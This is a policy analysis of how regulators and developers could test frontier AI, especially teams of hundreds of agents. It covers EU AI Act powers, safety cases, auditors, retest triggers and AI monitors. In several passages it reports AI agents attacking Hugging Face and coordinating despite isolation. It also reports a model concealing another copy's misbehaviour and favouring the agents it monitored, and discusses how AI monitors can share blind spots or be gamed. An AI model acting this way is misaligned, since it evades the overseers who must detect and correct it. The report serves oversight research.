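The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. If the results raise serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also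 fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Power | Hugging Face investigation | US voluntary framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions | Federal agencies decide | The Commission decides, within the grounds in the Act |
| Evidence | OpenAI supplied it | Developers supply it if they take part | The Commission can demand it |
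| Text | The investigators wrote it, and OpenAI could redact it | The government controls it | The Commission controls it, subject to confidentiality rules |
| Money | No fee, but free credits from OpenAI | Public | Public |
| Consequence | None | No formal power to stop a release | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |

The Commission doesn't have to approve a model before release, so its own evaluation may come after customers have started using it. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the sources of risk that developers should consider, but it doesn't specify how many agents to run in a test.

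Even these powers might not cover an incident like OpenAI's. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A regulator with authority only over products could have had to rely on OpenAI's consent, as METR and Redwood did.

### Voluntary or compulsory

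Voluntary work can start quickly. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the end of the period they investigated, and published four weeks later. Voluntary work also encourages frankness. The investigators found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, whereas staff facing a subpoena would probably let lawyers answer for them. An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation also has good reason to avoid losing it.

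Classified testing requires a government to tell a company something about the threats it fears, and the company to trust officials with its most valuable model. Supporters of voluntary testing can also point to this need for trust, but it is mostly an argument for secrecy, because a law could require developers to take the same classified test under the same security rules. Technology may reduce the trust each side needs. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect that guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations.

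The main argument for making tests compulsory is that the companies with the most to hide can refuse voluntary ones. Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems, with participation mandatory for companies (Roll Call, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also wants Congress to make federal reviews compulsory, because he thinks voluntary ones can't deal with the cyber risks of models such as Claude Mythos. Legal requirements would also help investigations. After the Hugging Face attack, a legal duty to preserve evidence could have saved some of the missing records and kept the main model available for replays.

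Required evaluations could also put some pressure on developers through insurance, even if no official had the power to stop a release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't price catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted third-party assessments. With reliable assessments, an insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. This would do little about harms too large for any insurer to cover.

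A government can misuse the power to compel companies. A federal judge ruled in 2026 that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Kahn, the judge found that the Pentagon had sought to retaliate against the company for refusing its preferred contract terms, though her ruling did not immediately remove the designation. If officials could also block a model because of a secret test, a company in a similar dispute would find it much harder to prove retaliation.

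This is a strong argument against giving officials an unlimited veto, but a much weaker one against making developers provide access, preserve records and allow evaluators to publish. Lawmakers could require all three and still let officials stop a release only in cases that meet published criteria, with a right to appeal to a court.

They would also have to define what a developer must submit. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he is open to mandatory testing before deployment, but that the "right version matters a lot", according to a reporter quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. For a group of agents, the right version includes the harness, the number of agents and their permissions. If a law requires only the model, a developer could comply without ever showing testers the system its customers or staff use.

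## Proposals for testing that can scale

Evaluators of frontier AI lack enough time with each model, tests hard enough for new models, money for large runs, access to developers' systems, and authority to act on what they find. Most proposals to improve testing would provide one or two of these. Most also deal with a single model or a whole company, so they would need adapting to cover a product in which hundreds of agents work together.

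### Testing from training onward

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the use of AI to build better AI, and the overall pace of progress. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when their staff start using it, and at general release.

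Developers have long accepted in their written policies that models should be tested at more than one stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before customers get it. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

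Outside testers could join in during training if the developer gave them checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at several points in training. They would run a few short automated tests on each checkpoint and start longer tests if the scores jumped. By the time the developer finished the model, the testers would have tuned their prompts and would know which abilities were changing fastest. That would relieve much of the time pressure of a three-week testing window.

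Group tests are too expensive for this routine. The cheaper version of the test whose cost was estimated earlier, with teams of up to 1,024 agents, needs about $890,000 of computing, so running it on ten checkpoints of one model would cost $8.9 million. Testers would probably use single agents on most checkpoints and save the large teams for one or two, so they could still discover a group's abilities late.

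### Which changes should trigger a new test

Evaluators can't repeat every test after every change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would start another review. Automated checks would monitor faster changes, such as altered settings, while auditors would periodically reassess what changes slowly, such as safety culture.

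OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, sets out when the company must review or revise its safety reports. It covers released models and, for some risks, models used internally. OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A developer that expanded a team of agents from 10 to 1,000 could argue that it had changed neither the model nor its integrations.

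A rule with a numerical threshold would be harder to avoid. Lawmakers could require a new test whenever the largest group of agents grows tenfold, or whenever agents gain a permission such as spending money, changing live software or starting other agents. Growing from 10 agents to 1,000 would then require two tests, or six if the rule required one at each doubling.

The earlier example of a behaviour that needs three agents to start it shows why testers should run a group at its new size rather than its old one. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting, at least three will start in about one run in 6,700 with a group of 100, and in about one run in 12 with a group of 1,000.

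Regulators would also have to decide which agents to count. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent it tested in July, so the planned group size was one, but about 1,200 of them made contact. A trigger based on the planned number would have missed the largest known case of agents organising themselves. It would be safer to count all the agents that could reach one another if the barriers between them failed. Customers who build their own harnesses are harder to cover, because the developer may see many requests from one account without knowing whether the agents behind them cooperate.

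### Using AI to evaluate AI

Only other AI systems can read the records of a thousand agents quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI expanded its use of AI monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Small classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

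OpenAI applies this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. After concluding on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of that model with tools.

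The system adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. Six hours of work by one agent costs $65 at the Zero Energy price of $10.90 an hour, so monitoring it would add $13. By comparison, the much more detailed Hugging Face investigation cost about $300 per transcript.

AI can ease the shortages of time and money for reading records. It helps much less with outdated tests, since METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models proposed were useful.

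Trust is a bigger problem, particularly when the tester and the tested model come from the same company. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the second monitor repeats the first one's verdict in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, both will miss 5.5%. Two models with similar training may well share a blind spot, and evaluators would need to plant examples of misbehaviour to measure how often both miss the same ones.

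A related model might also favour the agents it reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol often took the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it analysed for the Hugging Face investigators, and in another incident it tried to get a copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, including some with public weights, and by having people check a random sample. Neither precaution helps much with harm that comes from how agents combine their work, unless a reviewer also follows messages across the whole group.

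OpenAI has also proposed that the AI graders that decide a model's rewards in training should not see its step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that earns higher rewards, which would make the separate AI monitors that read this reasoning less useful.

### Making developers prove that a system is safe

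*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas in ordinary testing, evaluators look for a danger and a developer can take their failure to find one as permission to continue. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

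The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot seriously damage a company's network when used with these safeguards". It breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer then looks for gaps. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe three arguments that these cases usually rely on, and each becomes harder to make for a group:

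| Argument | Claim about one agent | What a group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the harmful task | A team may complete a task that one agent can't |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm | Monitoring has to cover messages and agents started by other agents |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt it | Agents may persuade one another to join in |

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

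Several of OpenAI's guidelines would help with groups of agents. Under them, developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, set up alarms that can halt a run automatically, and measure how often a model recognises a test, stopping training if the rate passes a set limit. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A developer could follow every one and still connect a thousand copies of the finished model without writing a new safety case.

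Test results alone can't support a strong claim about rare behaviour in large groups. Suppose a developer claims that a team of 1,000 agents breaks its limits in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 3,000 runs in which the team never broke its limits. One six-hour run costs about $65,000 at the Zero Energy price, so the test would cost nearly $200 million. The developer would have to rely partly on safeguards, for instance by showing that agents couldn't reach anything valuable even if they broke their limits.

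Safety cases also need a reviewer with the power to reject weak ones. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and some measured risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard could lead others to lower theirs. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Still, developers that write vague policies could easily submit vague safety cases.

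In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits of the risk reports Amodei wants to require, but similarly doubts that anyone could specify them in a way that a determined company couldn't game. A public list of claims that every case must address would help a little. For a product with many agents, the list could cover the largest group of agents, their permissions and what happens if one starts giving harmful instructions to the others.

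### Private auditors with a licence

Government institutes don't have enough staff to review every safety case, so Brundage and colleagues want a larger profession of private auditors. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by level and specialty. Above it, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

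Each audit report would give one of the four assurance levels described earlier, which Brundage and colleagues number AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, they depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more widely.

AAL-2 is a more useful minimum than AAL-1 for a group of agents. An AAL-1 auditor could accurately describe a model or a ten-agent product without having any reason to ask whether the company runs a thousand copies of it elsewhere. Accreditors could also make testing large groups a specialty with its own certificate. The first audits might be slow because few people have run such tests, but the certificate requirement would at least stop general auditors from claiming to have covered large groups.

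In June, Anthropic proposed a legal framework for outside review, alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Qualified outsiders would test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

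A government agency could also block or withdraw a model. Amodei wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Critics doubt that the rules Anthropic has drafted are strong enough to do this. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a system. The bill would also override important parts of state law. Amodei replied to Calvin, and wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

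### Sharing the work between countries

Building a hard test is slow, but other institutes can reuse it. AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to build. The network behind the NAAIMES guide has ten members, and if four of them built similar tests at that pace and staggered their work, the network would get a new one every five or six weeks. AISI alone would produce about two a year, and each would need to stay useful for much longer.

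OpenAI has argued for common international standards because they could help deal with uneven technical capacity between countries and prevent conflicting national rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. They could also define what counts as good evidence, so that one country could rely on another's results.

Institutes could share tests more easily than models. The American institute might run a Japanese test on a model that Japan's testers can't access, then send back scores and selected transcripts. That would have been useful when British testers had trouble getting access to new American models in September. But the institute that runs the test would control what its partners learn, and governments that don't trust each other would want to repeat the important parts of the test themselves.

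Sharing tests also spreads their mistakes, and a fault in a popular international test could affect even more evaluations than the one in Irregular's environment did. Every additional user makes it more likely that the questions leak into training data. The network could keep some tests within two or three institutes and compare the results with those from the shared tests.

For large groups of agents, countries could divide up the testing of different harnesses and team sizes, but they would still need the developer's computers. Ten institutes with permission to run 128 agents each can't combine their allowances into one team of 1,280 unless the developer lets all the agents work together.

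### Slowing development until tests catch up

Evaluators could also catch up if developers slowed down. Employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for the ability to slow down. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach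 critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Under the November essay's plan, a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days after training it, and regulators could extend that period. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would keep people involved in development and give them time for more extensive safety tests. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

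Fourteen days is shorter than the 22 that SecureBio had between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release. A 60-day wait would be enough for most existing tests, and 90 days would leave time to repeat them, but neither is long enough to build another test like Zero Energy. A general slowdown would help more with building new tests. If the doubling time of models' time horizons rose from four months to eight, horizons would grow by about 54%, instead of nearly 140%, while testers spent five months on a new test.

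The waiting period also places few limits on groups of agents. Anthropic still uses its new models for safety and security research during the 14 days, once it considers them safe for internal use. During that time, a developer could also run ten times as many agents on its previous model, or give them a better harness, without breaking the rule.

OpenAI has suggested thresholds instead of a fixed wait. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking a model past each agreed level of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If every company followed the same rules, one that held back would lose less to its rivals. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass it, so its effect on testing is still unknown.

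Both governments whose cooperation would matter most rejected the September plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He noted in the November essay that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. On those figures, a delay of some weeks would threaten the American lead much less than the extra year or two he hoped for.

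Others object to the people who would run such a system. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that the regulator becomes the single point of failure, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* agrees that oversight has serious gaps but doubts that policymakers could design good mandatory standards at this stage. Lawmakers could answer some of these objections by publishing criteria and allowing appeals. The doubt about competence would be harder to answer, since testers haven't settled how to test a group of agents.

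Competition is also a practical obstacle. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect customers from untested models but would do nothing about agents working inside a company, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

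### Limited release, monitoring and resilience

Some failures appear only when people use a system for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks, which the company gave to a small number of staff. The model behaved badly in ways the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs, then restored limited access.

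Developers can do the same with customers by starting with a few and adding more as they learn. Each failure suggests a new test, which helps with the problem of outdated tests. Customers also do many more runs than testers can. If a group of agents misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a tester who does ten runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Twenty customers who each do ten runs a day would be likely to see it within a week. But the failure would happen on a customer's systems, so a limited release only makes sense when the developer can stop and repair the damage.

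OpenAI has built a faster way to stop its own research agents. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that its "Control Room" can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. If 1,000 agents each used tokens as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, they would use about 46 million in that time. If staff first needed an hour to receive an alert and check it, the agents would use about 4.7 billion. Most of the delay would then come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

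False alarms also become a bigger burden as teams grow. Suppose a monitor raises one for every 1,000 agent-hours. A team of 10 agents would have one about every four days, and a team of 1,000 would have one every hour. If each alarm stopped the large team for 30 minutes, the team would be idle for about a third of the time. A developer would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, or to stop only the agent that set it off, which might let the rest of a group carry on.

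Society can also prepare for failures that no test or monitor will prevent. OpenAI's policy blueprint combines a stronger CAISI with a national resilience strategy for computing, biodefence and cybersecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented that the duties listed in the blueprint have to be carried out in order, and that the blueprint leaves out the first steps. For example, a government can't act on a severe-risk evaluation until someone has the staff and methods to do one.

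Resilience helps however many agents an attacker uses. A hospital that fixes its software and keeps offline backups is safer in every case. But doing this across a whole economy takes years, and vaccines or backups won't undo every kind of harm. Limited release also stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back or monitor how people use them.

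### From 10 agents to 1,000

Suppose a developer has already released a model in a product that runs up to 10 agents. It wants to allow 1,000 from 1 March 2027 without changing the model or the agents' permissions. The rules would lead to very different launches:

| Rule | What the developer would have to do | Earliest use of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, as reported | Apparently nothing, because the model is the same | 1 March |
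| OpenAI's reporting triggers | Revise its report if it decides that the change increases risk | 1 March |
| Risk assessments proposed by Amodei | Probably nothing, because training, internal use and release have already begun | 1 March |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Nothing, because it is not using a new model to build a better one | 1 March |
| Retest after a tenfold increase | Submit teams of 100 and 1,000 for testing | 1 March, if testers get access in early February |
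| Safety case extended to products | Argue that 1,000 agents are acceptably safe and wait for a reviewer to agree | When the reviewer accepts the case |
| Audit with stated assumptions | Get a new review, because the old one assumed 10 agents | Some weeks or months later, for limited assurance |
| Limited release in steps | Allow 30 agents on 1 March, then 100, 300 and 1,000 at two-week intervals | 12 April, if nothing goes wrong |

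Four of the eight rules would let the developer launch on the planned date without an outside check. Those rules might still catch a problem if the developer chose to act on it. Under Amodei's plan, the authorities could stop a product they found unacceptable, but they would first have to hear about the change.

The retest is demanding even with three weeks' notice. Running five six-hour tasks one after another takes only 30 hours, but under the token limit that OpenAI first set for the Hugging Face investigators, only about half the team could run at once. The five runs would also produce 5,000 transcripts. Reading them as closely as those investigators did would cost $1.5 million, so testers would use cheaper AI monitors and reserve close reading for suspicious cases. Several national institutes could divide the reading if the developer agreed to share the records.

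If the product has the hidden fault described earlier, which needs three agents to start it and affects about 8% of runs with 1,000 agents, five such runs would have about a one-in-three chance of revealing it. The limited release would almost certainly miss it at 30 and 100 agents and probably miss it at 300, where it affects about one run in 280. It would become obvious soon after 12 April, when a hundred customer runs would produce about eight cases. Customers would then depend on monitoring that follows the whole group of agents, and on a developer willing to go back to 300 agents.

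### Combining the proposals

Triggers, safety cases and accredited auditors fit together well. At a set trigger point, the developer must stop and explain in a safety case why the larger group of agents is safe. An auditor with access to private evidence then checks the explanation. A law would have to give someone the power to refuse permission to continue. Pooled tests would keep the auditors' methods up to date, and a limited release could reveal behaviour too rare to appear in a handful of runs.

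The ratings below are judgements. They assume that each rule explicitly names groups of agents. Most of the published proposals would need changes to do this.

| Proposal | Time | Outdated tests | Cost | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from training onward | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Retesting after set triggers | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| AI-assisted evaluation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
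| Safety cases | Partly | No | Partly, because the developer pays | Partly | Only if a reviewer can refuse |
| Accredited auditors | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Pooled national testing | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Slower development | Yes | Partly | No | No | Only if a law requires it |
| Limited release and monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Triggers, safety cases and auditors, with a legal power to refuse | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
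| The same, with pooled tests and limited release | Yes | Yes | Partly, because large runs stay expensive | Yes | Yes |
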